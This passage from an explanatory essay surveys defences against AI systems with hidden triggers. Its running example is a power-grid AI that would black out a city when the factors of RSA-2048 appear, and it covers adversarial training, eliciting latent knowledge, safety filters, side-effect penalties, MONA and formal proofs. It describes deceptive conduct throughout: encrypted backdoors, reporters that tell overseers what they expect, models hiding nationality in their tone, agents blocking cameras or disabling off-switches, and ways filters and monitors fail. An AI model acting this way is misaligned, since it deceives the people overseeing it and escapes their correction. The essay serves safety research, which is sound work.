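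These answers are only as good as the overseer's forecasts, and discoveries like this autumn's cryptographic weaknesses are hard to forecast.

Readers of Gao's first post discussed another way to avoid producing the factors: editing the AI so that it acts as if it had already seen them. If part of the network encodes "when RSA-2048 is factored, do harm", a small change might turn it into "do harm". The adversary could look for such changes, and the developers could train the AI until no small change made it dangerous.

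But this could also penalise useful abilities. A good grid controller might predict what an attacker would do in order to defend against the attack, and a small edit that sends those predictions to the switches would make the controller carry out the attack itself. An emergency shutdown rule has the same problem, since removing its condition may be enough to black out a district. Hubinger's weighting avoids false alarms like these because it counts only situations that might really arise, and nobody expects random edits to the controller's network.

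### Triggers hidden in the computation

The overseer has to understand the AI well enough to estimate how it would react. Christiano saw some hope for this because an AI that waits for the factors has to keep looking for them. It may multiply numbers from its messages every day in training without ever finding a match, and someone who could see inside the network might notice this strange activity long before the factors appeared.

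However, the AI could do the same calculation in a form that nobody recognises. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, efficient outside filters cannot detect some harmful behaviour.

Hubinger answers that the overseer should be uncertain about anything it can't see into. Suppose a controller contains an encrypted block that means either "open every switch" or "do nothing", and the overseer thinks both equally likely. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the factors arrive, the penalty is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Designers who accept a risk of at most 0.001 would reject the controller.

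The overseer would reject opaque but harmless AIs in the same way, so the scheme is useful only if developers can build an AI that is transparent enough to pass and still good at its job. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition. Among other things, he wants transparency tools to predict broadly what an AI would do in situations that nobody can show it directly, such as the publication of the factors.

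In Hubinger's scheme, the overseer is a stronger version of the AI itself, for example a person who can consult the AI while judging it. If the AI is deceptive, its help may be deceptive too. Hubinger suggests using an older version that the developers still trust. If they have saved 1,000 versions since then, the older one can find where the unacceptable behaviour appeared by halving the range each time, which takes about ten steps. The developers then retrain from just before that point. This works only if the AI can't learn to fool the older version in the meantime.

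Christiano warned that repeated retraining might remove the failures people can understand and leave the ones they can't. He thought that developers who weren't very confident in their tools should treat one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a version of relaxed adversarial training that calculates the probability of catastrophe from the structure of the network. In its simplest example, a detector raises an alarm only when an action scores too high on 20 measures at once. If each score independently has a 1 in 100 chance of being too high, the probability of an alarm is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Sampling would almost certainly never find such a case, but its probability is easy to calculate.

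The methods' weak point is that they can treat related calculations as independent. Suppose a network calculates a complicated yes-or-no answer twice, in two different layers, and raises the alarm if the answers match. The answers always match, but a method that analyses one layer at a time may treat them as two coin tosses and estimate the risk at 50 per cent instead of 100. The methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments when the proposal appeared. The Alignment Research Center also accepts that an AI could escape them by waiting for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, if the testers can't produce the solution or don't know about it. It hopes to fix this by including in the estimate whatever the AI knows about the situations it will meet.

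### Testing the machine as well as the AI

Gao's test replaces the AI with a dummy to test the checker, so the result is the same whether or not the real AI has a rule about RSA-2048. Relaxed adversarial training tests the AI itself, usually before deployment. Together they would cover an AI that removes the checker and one that sends harmful commands when the factors appear, but both could still miss the substation network.

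The AI proposes that network on an ordinary day, after reading an ordinary list of power cuts. The adversary can easily produce this situation without a pseudo-input. Deciding whether the proposal is acceptable is hard, because the answer depends on what the network will do when someone publishes the factors years later.

The overseer would therefore have to apply the method to the substation network itself and estimate how likely the network is to open the switches if it receives the factors. The overseer would have to do the same for every other complicated machine the AI wants to build, and for any machines those machines build in turn. The AI that trained the network may be able to estimate this much better than the grid's engineers can, but the engineers would need a way to get an honest answer from it.

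## Can the AI be asked whether its action is dangerous?

Developers usually teach an AI to answer questions by rewarding answers that people judge correct. If the AI knows something those people don't, this training may teach it to give the answer they expect. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu look for a way to train an AI to report what it knows, even when nobody can check the answer.

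### Two reporters that pass the same test

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after a possible plan, and the AI looks for a plan whose footage people would approve of. As with the altered control-room screens, the footage can look fine because the plan tampers with the camera, which still shows a diamond after a thief has taken it. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

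More cameras would help only until the AI found a plan that fooled them all. Christiano, Cotra and Xu instead propose adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on simple scenes where they are sure of the answer, such as those where a weak AI tampers clumsily with the camera. They hope it will also answer correctly about plans too complicated for them to follow.

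At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training:

- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's own representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in the building, the translator finds the diamond and reports where it is.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and reports that.

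The translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so they get the same score. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes. After a skilful theft, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. An AI that chose its plans by consulting the simulator would still have a reason to tamper with the camera.

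Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this worry into two theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one example, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and an AI learns from the labels. Even if every label is right, the AI may have learned to predict what the engineer would say, and would then call code correct when it has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. They proved that if an evaluator, such as this engineer, makes mistakes that the AI can learn, every AI that earns the highest possible reward in all situations imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an imitator.

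The second result gives no probability, and it covers only training methods that don't favour some equally successful AIs over others. Real training might happen to favour the translator, and a method that looked inside the AI could be designed to favour it. The theorems also assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables. That may be false for a large neural network, which might have no internal counterpart to an engineer's idea of an overloaded line.

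Designers can't avoid the problem by asking a predictor only for futures in which the diamond is safe. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that they can specify that the camera shows a diamond, but not that the diamond is actually there.

### Which question to ask

Gao saw that a solution would also help with events that nobody can simulate. Before the AI installs its neural network at the 400 substations, the engineers could ask whether it thinks the installation would put the world into a vulnerable state. If it said yes, they could refuse the installation without factoring anything.

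A more obvious question is "If someone published the factors of RSA-2048, would you black out the city?" The AI might truthfully answer no, because the engineers would question it about the command and then block the command. It might later propose a software update that removes this questioning, so that nobody is questioning it by the time a mathematician publishes the factors. To stop this, the engineers have to ask what the update would do to the grid's defences, which is again the question about vulnerable states.

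The obvious question, what the AI would do on seeing the factors, also covers only the AI's own behaviour. The AI could truthfully answer that it would do nothing, even if the substation network it had built would then open every switch.

The engineers should also ask for a probability. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the AI considers most likely. By that definition, an AI that assigned a 40 per cent probability to a vulnerability would be honest in answering no, even if the engineers would accept a risk of at most 0.1 per cent.

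### Training without an answer key

Gao notes that this use needs a somewhat stronger kind of elicitation than the vault does. The vault's reporter has to answer about unfamiliar plans, but people have already asked it the same question, whether the diamond is there, and marked its answers in easier cases. Nobody can mark an answer to "What will this network do after it receives the factors of RSA-2048?", because that would mean running the network on the factors. The training data therefore can't contain correct answers to such questions, and the AI's answer depends entirely on how it generalises from other questions.

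Developers could get closer than this suggests by giving the AI practice on events that it can't simulate but they can. They could choose two secret primes of 309 digits, multiply them, and build thousands of practice controllers that react in different ways to the factors of the product. The AI would see the controllers and the product, but not the primes, and would predict what each controller would do. The developers could then run the controllers with the primes and mark the predictions.

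The ambiguity between the two reporters comes back here. The AI might learn to predict what a controller would do or what the developers' test will show, and for the practice numbers these predictions are the same. But the developers have no factors of RSA-2048 to feed in, so their test would show the lights staying on, and an AI that had learned to predict the test would call every controller safe.

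*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to encourage the better generalisation. Developers train the model to answer for evaluators of varying quality, then ask it in deployment to answer for an ideal one. For the grid, that would be an evaluator who has the factors. But no training example comes from such an evaluator, so the method still depends on the model extending the pattern correctly.

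### Not saying and not knowing

Elicitation can recover only what the AI knows. An AI that wrote a rule about RSA-2048 into the substation code probably knows about the rule. An AI that trained a neural network on records of power cuts may not know how the network would respond to the factors of RSA-2048. If a contractor supplied a controller containing encrypted instructions, an AI without the key can't know what they do, so even an honest answer would be a guess.

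An AI may not even know how it would behave. A network can react to the factors without containing any description of that reaction, just as people can have a reflex they have never noticed. An AI that recommends controller B for its lower costs may never have considered forged commands. This is why Gao calls the link to eliciting latent knowledge partial.

Suppose 40 of 800 proposals, or 5 per cent, would make the grid vulnerable. The AI knows about 20 of them, admits to 15 when asked, and never flags a safe proposal. If the engineers refuse those 15, the remaining 785 proposals still include 25 dangerous ones, or 3.2 per cent. A perfect method of elicitation would reveal all 20 that the AI knows about, but the remaining 780 proposals would still include 20 dangerous ones, or 2.6 per cent.

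Researchers can sometimes tell the two failures apart with a *probe*, a small program that reads an answer from a network's internal numbers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model read a list of an ant's moves on a grid and judged whether a statement about where the ant ended up was true. Guessing would score 0.5. On short paths, the model's own output scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70, so the model had worked out more than its output showed. On paths too long for the model to follow silently, the output scored 0.54 and the probe only 0.58, so there was almost nothing for the probe to find.

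The same paper gives a reason to doubt some earlier claims about hidden knowledge. When a model writes its own answers, a simple program that uses ten features of the visible text can predict whether they are correct at least as well as a probe can. In such cases, the probe's success doesn't show that the model contains information that is absent from its text.

If the AI doesn't know, its most useful answer is to say so, because the engineers can then refuse the network or have someone study it. Current methods are poor at this. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed solutions to school maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. Some methods judged the maths well, but all of them were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths.

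### Getting secrets out by questioning

The results are better for knowledge that a model has and withholds. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed instructions written in a simple code, and a third adapted its advice to the user's gender. A smaller model then had to guess the secret.

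The most effective methods inserted text into the conversation. For example, the researchers began the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let the model continue. This raised the guesser's success rate above 90 per cent for the coded instructions and for the user's gender, where a random guess would be right half the time. Demands for the secret word mostly failed, though asking for it in another language helped.

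Reading the models' internal states also helped, but less. A model can refuse to answer without activating the secret internally, which leaves nothing to read. This could easily happen on the grid, since an AI can answer "No, it's safe" without working out what the substation network would do.

Those secrets came from a single round of training, which may have made them easier to extract. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied a more natural case, Chinese language models whose developers had trained them to censor political subjects. The researchers wrote 90 questions on 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model. They asked the censored models each question ten times.

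One of these models, a version of Qwen3, gave 26 per cent of the facts at first and 73 per cent after the researchers trained it further on general examples of honesty. The examples had nothing to do with the censored subjects, so the facts must already have been stored in the model. Ordinary chat training also made its answers more truthful, which suggests that part of the gain came from weakening the censorship.

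The models also judged their own answers nearly as well as an uncensored judge did when the researchers presented those answers as another model's work. But when the researchers asked the same Qwen3 model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate, it answered yes more often after true answers than after false ones. No method removed all the falsehoods.

An engineer could copy the better version of this test by showing the AI its own proposal as if a rival had written it. That might expose a danger the AI recognises but has learned not to mention. It wouldn't help if the AI had never recognised the danger.

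### Reading internal states in plain words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic developed for turning a model's internal states into text. The researchers trained one copy of a language model to describe a list of internal numbers in words, and another copy to rebuild the numbers from the description. A description gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions for most of the training.

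Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a model that researchers had deliberately given a hidden motive. Automated investigators found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time with these descriptions and less than 3 per cent of the time without them. The descriptions helped a lot, but investigators who had them still missed the motive in at least 85 per cent of attempts.

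The descriptions also suggested that Claude recognised 26 per cent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark as a test, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Nobody can check these figures directly because nobody can observe what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed the situation and checked whether the descriptions changed too. When they rewrote test scenarios to look more realistic, for example, the descriptions mentioned testing less often.

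They also tested whether a description captured something that affected the model's behaviour. They asked Claude for an odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted the change back into internal numbers and added it to the model's state. Claude then gave odd numbers more often. The details of the descriptions are unreliable, though, and sometimes include phrases that are not in the text the model was reading.

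Grid engineers could use the same kind of indirect check by changing the AI's proposal so that the substation network is disconnected from all news feeds. This should make the network less vulnerable to the publication of the factors, so the AI's estimate of the danger should fall. If it doesn't, the engineers have a reason to distrust the estimate. A lower estimate may mean that the AI understands the danger, or only that it has learned that people worry about news feeds.

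Another approach is to train one model, a reader, to answer questions about a second model's internal state. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that such a reader could recover facts that the second model had learned in extra training and that appeared nowhere in its input. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that training a reader on models with a secret word can leave it unable to detect the concept it should reveal.

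### When nobody has the answers

In all the tests of secrets, the researchers could check the answers. Cywiński and colleagues had chosen the secret word themselves, and Casademunt and colleagues could look up what happened in Tiananmen Square. They could therefore try many methods and keep the ones that worked. The engineers can't do this for RSA-2048, because they can't check any answer until the factors appear.

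Some methods don't need human answers. One searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are consistent with each other and that the model can easily predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used it on a task where human annotators were right only 60 per cent of the time, and it worked better than prompting the model with their labels. But the method did no better than guessing when the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, without telling the model. It finds distinctions that are already prominent in the model, and "vulnerable to the publication of RSA-2048's factors" may not be one of them.

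Canavan and colleagues tested several methods of this kind under harder conditions. In one experiment, the prompt for a maths problem mentioned that somebody agreed with one of the solutions, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. They had partly detected what somebody believed instead of what was true, a failure similar to the human simulator's.

Another experiment resembled the checker's job. The methods had to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. When at least 99 per cent of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on an easier subject, statements about which of two numbers is larger, scored 0.87 on a large model and 0.67 on a smaller one.

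The researchers could report those scores because they knew which commands were malicious. They warn that without that knowledge, a method's failure may go unnoticed until it causes a catastrophe. None of their experiments involved an AI trying to defeat the method.

Asking the AI would still be worthwhile. A warning about the substation network could be enough for the engineers to reject the network, and if the warning were false, they would lose only a useful backup system. An assurance that the network is safe is much less useful, because it could come from an AI that has understood the network, one that has never considered the question, or one that has learned what engineers like to hear.

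## Can an AI be limited to actions that stay safe whatever happens?

If engineers can't get a trustworthy answer about the substation network, they can still refuse to install it, just as they would refuse a proposal to remove the checker. Gao points out that they only need to know whether an action could make the world vulnerable, not whether it does.

This approach replaces the set of vulnerable states, V, which nobody can compute, with a larger set, W, that is easy to recognise. If W contains all of V, an action that keeps the grid out of W also keeps it out of V. The drawback is that the designers also refuse harmless actions that lead to a state in W but not in V.

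The designers could adopt a modest rule and refuse any new software that can switch power lines without review. That excludes controller B and the programs at the 400 substations, but not an upgrade with a hidden bug that lets some commands skip review, because nobody knows the bug is there. The designers could refuse all changes to control software, but the AI might then hire a contractor whose software has the same bug. Gao sees no natural point at which to stop widening the rule, because any lasting change to the world might be a hidden preparation for harm.

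Suppose 40 of the AI's 800 proposals would make the grid vulnerable. A rule that refuses those 40 and 160 harmless ones still leaves 600 useful proposals. A rule against all lasting changes might leave only 50, such as a proposal to charge a battery tonight. If the grid's current relays accept forged commands, this stricter rule could also keep the grid in danger, because replacing the relays is a lasting change.

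As a compromise for weak optimisers, Gao suggests training a detector to recognise actions that create another agent, and refusing those actions. The detector would make mistakes, but an AI that doesn't search for them might rarely run into one.

### A short simulation with a safe ending

Control engineers can get a lasting safety guarantee from a short simulation. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s can brake at 5 m/s². It stops in 4 seconds at an average speed of 10 m/s, so it needs 40 metres. If those 40 metres are clear and standing still is safe, the car can stop and will be safe for as long as it remains parked. The engineers only have to simulate the 4 seconds of braking.

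The parked car is in an *invariant set*, a set of states that a system never leaves while it follows a known fallback behaviour, whichever disturbances on a stated list occur. The car's fallback is to keep the brake on, and the list might include strong wind and a moderate slope. If the list also includes trains, a car parked on a level crossing is outside the set.

The checker lets the car drive as well as stop by testing each proposed action followed by braking. Suppose the driving software makes a decision every half second and proposes continuing at 20 metres per second. The car would travel 10 metres before the next decision and then need 40 metres to stop, so the checker requires 50 clear metres. If the next proposal fails the test, the car can still brake in the 40 metres that the previous test reserved, so a car that starts with a safe plan always has one.

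Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, turned this pattern into a general method called a *predictive safety filter*. It works as follows:

1. A learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The filter looks for a plan that starts with this action, stays within the safety limits and ends in a set of states known to be safe.
3. If it finds one, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest action that does start such a plan.
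4. If no such plan exists, the filter falls back on the remainder of its previous plan, which leads to the safe set.

They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum. The learning algorithm had to swing it from hanging down to pointing straight up without going more than 5 degrees too far. Every backup plan had to bring the pendulum back near the bottom within 20 steps and leave it moving slowly enough to need no further control. After eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of practice, the algorithm got the pendulum upright without breaking a limit, but it broke the limits when run without the filter.

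### What the guarantee covers

Because the model is never exact, Wabersich and Zeilinger leave a safety margin that grows towards the end of each plan. Their guarantee holds with a chosen probability, as long as the model's error stays within a stated bound at every step.

For the car, a wet road might halve the braking to 2.5 m/s². Stopping then takes 8 seconds and 80 metres. A filter that always reserves this distance is safe on wet roads even if it can't predict rain. On ice, with braking of only 0.5 m/s², the car would need 400 metres. If the designers didn't list ice, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

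Wabersich and Zeilinger later warned, in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), that even minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. They added a recovery procedure that steers the system back towards states from which a safe plan exists.

The list of disturbances can include events that nobody can simulate. Designers don't need the factors of RSA-2048 if they can show that the grid stays safe after *any* message. For example, they could install a simple device, outside the AI's control, that prevents more than two of the 400 substations from opening their switches at once. Then at most two substations can open their switches, whatever the neural network does when the factors appear. The checker can simulate all 400 ways to choose one substation and all 79,800 ways to choose two. Someone must still show that the device works, perhaps by formal verification.

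The device would also stop the operators from opening 20 switches at once, which they may need to do in a storm. It prevents only harm done through those switches, so it would not stop the AI from emailing the grid's security plans to a contractor.

A power grid also has no obvious equivalent of a parked car, because turning everything off is the harm the designers want to avoid. A safe fallback would have to keep the hospitals supplied through storms and equipment failures for years, and finding one may be harder than checking the AI's original proposal.

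### Penalising large changes

If nobody can specify a safe set, designers can instead make the AI pay for large changes to the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many future options an action removes. Let R(x; s) be a number from 0 to 1 that shows how easily the AI can get from state x to state s. The penalty is the average, over all states s, of

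max(R(baseline; s) − R(current state; s), 0).

The baseline is the state that would have occurred without the action. If the AI scraps a transformer, every state that includes the working transformer becomes harder to reach, so the penalty rises. The AI's score is its reward for the task minus a multiple of this penalty.

*Attainable utility preservation* measures an action's effects using goals instead of states. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give the AI a set of extra goals and calculate how well it could achieve each one after acting and after doing nothing. The penalty adds up the sizes of the differences, so making a goal easier to achieve counts as much as making it harder. In their small test worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to discourage damage that nobody had listed.

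Counting gains in the AI's ability to pursue goals, as well as losses, helps protect the checker. An AI that removed the checker could pursue almost any goal more freely, so removing it should get a large penalty even though no rollout contains the factors of RSA-2048.

The results depend heavily on the baseline, the state with which the AI compares the world. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. An AI that uses the starting state as its baseline takes the sushi off the belt so that nobody can eat it. In another test, the AI earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. If the baseline is a world in which the AI never acted, the vase is broken in that world, so the AI collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems.

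Doing nothing isn't always safe, though. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) explains that the baseline represents what happens by default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a winding road. The car would crash if the AI did nothing, so the AI gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if an overheating line on the grid is about to black out a city, the penalty may do little to discourage the AI from blacking out the city in another way.

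Delayed effects are another difficulty. In an example from Turner and colleagues, people will shut the AI down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Suppose one of its extra goals gives a point for every step it stays on, with each point worth 0.996 times the one before. The AI can collect 250 points if it disables the switch now, and 249 if it waits one step first. The penalty for disabling the switch now is the difference, which is only 1, although an AI that kept doing nothing would lose nearly all of those points.

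Turner and colleagues solved this by comparing futures in which the AI does nothing for several further steps. Their revised method passed all five of their tests, including an off-switch test that the simpler version had failed. But the change requires simulation again, and both research teams gave their agents perfect models for these comparisons. If neither future contains the factors of RSA-2048, the comparison can't show what the substation network would do with them.

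Designers could make the penalty so strong that the AI avoids building anything unfamiliar, but in Turner and colleagues' tests, an AI never went to its goal when the penalty's weight was above 1.

A newer method adjusts the weight automatically. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use several weaker AI systems or other scoring methods to judge how far each action departs from a cautious alternative. The weight λ then changes after every action by

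η × (observed loss − α),

where α is the acceptable average loss and η controls the speed of adjustment. The method keeps the long-run average loss at or below α, even if conditions change unpredictably, as long as a sufficiently cautious AI would avoid losses. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the rates of harmful behaviour closely matched the chosen targets.

This rule can make the AI less cautious while a vulnerable state persists. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.01, every action without a loss lowers the weight λ by 0.001. Suppose the AI installs the substation network and then makes 1,000 decisions without a loss, which takes about three and a half days at one every five minutes. λ falls by 1, although the danger remains. A limit on the average loss also allows a single disaster if the AI makes enough harmless decisions to keep the average low.

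### Approval in place of outcomes

Developers can also stop rewarding an AI for what happens later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests one way to do this, a Google DeepMind training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so if weakening the checker today leads to more reward next year, training encourages the AI to weaken it. MONA counts only the immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be. The overseer judges this without seeing the outcome.

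In one experiment, a language model processed made-up loan applications. It had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten version. Nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality.

Ordinary training taught the model to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, then used this hint in its decision. The model trained with MONA did about as well as a model can without knowing the nationality. When the researchers swapped the nationalities in the applications, the ordinarily trained model's accuracy fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

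In another experiment, a model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on independent ones. The third experiment used a simple simulated world in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. Agents trained to plan far ahead blocked a camera with one box so that they could collect a reward for both boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

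These benefits depend on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the loan experiment but replaced the overseer's judgement with a simulated outcome. A fixed copy of the model made the final decision, and the result determined the approval score. The model again learned to hide the nationality in its tone. Using the grid checker's rollouts to decide which actions to reward could therefore bring back the incentive that MONA removes.

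Farquhar and colleagues see one advantage in simulated outcomes. If the simulator lacks some feature of the real world, training gives the AI no incentive to exploit that feature. An AI trained this way would have no incentive to prepare for the factors of RSA-2048, but also none to protect the grid against them.

MONA also limits how far an AI can surpass its overseers. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so MONA would have been unlikely to teach it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the AI systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought people could still detect and correct.

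MONA also does not prevent an AI from misleading the overseer in a single step, and it gives no guarantee about how the trained AI will behave. It would not stop the AI from recommending controller B, because installing B takes one step and the engineers can easily understand and approve of saving €2 million a year.

### Rules that look one step ahead

Other safety rules test what an action does to existing protections instead of predicting the eventual harm. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes such rules for *corrigible* AI systems, which let people correct them or shut them down. The AI has five aims, in strict order of priority:

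1. Wait for human approval.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that greatly change what it could achieve, measured by a version of attainable utility preservation.
5. Do its task.

The weights are far enough apart that doing the task better can't make up for breaking a safety rule. The first four aims concern only the present step. The AI compares the estimated chance that the off-switch works before and after an action, so nobody has to predict when people might need the switch. If new software would lower that chance from 99.9 to 99.0 per cent, the AI gets a penalty.

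The grid's designers could protect other features in the same way. If they listed "every switching operation waits for the checker", controller B would fail the check immediately, even without a forged command. The lost protection is visible on the day of installation, which is an advantage over both rollouts and penalties for model uncertainty. But the designers have to know which protections to list. A new relay that accepts only one kind of digital signature may leave every listed protection intact and still become dangerous when someone breaks that kind of signature.

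Small losses could also add up. If the rule ignored any drop of 0.1 percentage points, 500 such drops could cut the chance that the off-switch works from 99.9 to 49.9 per cent. Nayebi therefore adds a running measure of lost control, and a corrigible AI can't take an action expected to raise that measure more than doing nothing would. Any new agent the AI creates must have the same five aims, so the designers still need to decide whether a program at a substation counts as an agent.

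Nayebi gives an upper limit on the chance that the AI breaks a safety rule when its aims and planning are slightly inaccurate. The limit is proportional to those errors and grows rapidly with the number of decisions. If each decision counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the formula multiplies the errors by about 170 for 100 decisions and about 2.3 million for 1,000. The grid's AI makes 1,000 decisions in three and a half days, so its errors would have to be extremely small for the limit to be useful.

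Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break the rules. The paper then states that a randomised test can efficiently decide whether an agent has exactly zero chance of breaking them within a limited number of steps. That claim seems too strong, because a programmer could write an agent that misbehaves only if a random message solves a given logic puzzle. The test would then efficiently show whether the puzzle has a solution, which would give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think that is impossible.

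### Mistakes that people can still correct

Designers can relax these restrictions if each mistake does little harm and people can correct it. Christiano described this situation in *low stakes alignment*. When conditions change, an AI may make poor decisions, but its developers can keep retraining it on new data until it adapts. If no small group of decisions matters much, the AI does little total harm while it adapts.

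Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, define this more precisely. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost compared with the best available decision, and let k be the delay before retraining. The setting is low-stakes if ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake. If the training objective is perfect, the total loss over T decisions grows at most in proportion to

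ρ × k × √T.

The average loss per decision therefore shrinks as T grows. Suppose the AI only decides when to charge batteries, a bad decision costs at most €100, and the company retrains the AI every day. If the AI decides every five minutes, it makes 288 decisions a day, so ρ × k is €28,800, which a large power company can afford.

Buhl and colleagues apply the idea to an AI that does research inside an AI company. One copy answers questions but can't run programs. Another works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a research report. The developers then reset the data centre, which erases anything harmful the AI built there. But a reset can't undo what people do with the report. If it recommends controller B and a power company installs it, the effects may last 20 years.

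Controller B is easy to reverse, since engineers could reinstall controller A in an afternoon. A penalty that applied only to irreversible changes would therefore be zero. But reversibility prevents harm only if

time to notice the danger + time to correct it < time from the event to the harm.

An afternoon is fast enough if people learn of a way to forge signatures months before anyone uses it, but far too slow if the first sign of trouble is a forged command.

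Entering a vulnerable state unnoticed therefore breaks the low-stakes condition. The single decision to install B can lead to a €1 billion blackout, so ρ is enormous. Until the forged command arrives, however, the company's records show only savings of about €5,500 a day, so retraining the AI on them would encourage it to recommend B to other companies too.

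## Can proofs or probability bounds replace simulation?

Neither the company's records nor its rollouts contain a forged command, but a proof doesn't need an example of one. A proof that a program behaves well on every possible input covers the factors of RSA-2048 without anyone having to find them.

Take two short programs that control the grid's switches. Every five minutes, each reads a message from the news feed.

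- The *timetable program* saves the message in a log, looks up the time of day in a table and sets the switches as the table says.
- The *trigger program* does the same, unless the message contains the factors of RSA-2048. In that case it opens every switch.

Engineers want to prove that neither program ever opens every switch. The timetable program's commands depend only on its table, which has one entry for each five-minute slot in the day. The engineers check all 288 entries. They also have to show that a very long message can't spill into the memory that holds the table. There are more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 bytes, but the proof doesn't examine them individually.

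The same attempt fails for the trigger program. A proof would have to show that no message can reach the harmful line, which would mean that RSA-2048 has no factors. It does have factors, so some message can reach that line.

The engineers can even prove that the program is dangerous. If a number N is an odd prime, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by N leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2³²³² by 3233 leaves 1581, so 3233 must be a product of smaller numbers, although the calculation doesn't reveal them. A computer can run the same test on RSA-2048 in well under a second. The result proves that some message would black out the city, even though nobody can write it.

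### Programs that nobody can classify

Some programs, such as the controller waiting for an all-zero SHA-512 hash, are hard to prove either safe or unsafe, and no checker could settle every such case. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose a controller runs some harmless calculation Q and opens every switch if Q ever finishes. A procedure that could always tell whether such a controller is safe could also tell whether any given calculation finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible.

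Rice's theorem still allows a procedure that answers either "safe" or "not proved". The designers would refuse every program that was not proved safe, including some harmless ones. They would refuse fewer harmless programs if programmers wrote code that was easier to prove safe, for example by putting a fixed limit on every loop and keeping the code that commands the switches short and separate. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that mathematicians' dream of a universal "proof machine" turned out to be impossible in its strongest form, but that people built useful proof tools anyway.

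Nobody writes a neural network this way, but someone may be able to replace one with a program. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool analyzed the network and produced Python code that did the same job, and a proof tool then showed that the code was correct for all numbers. If this worked for the network at the 400 substations, the engineers could replace it with the code. But the speaker calls addition a toy example, and converting a network that contains a block of encrypted instructions would probably produce code that contains the same block.

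### What 123 software libraries show

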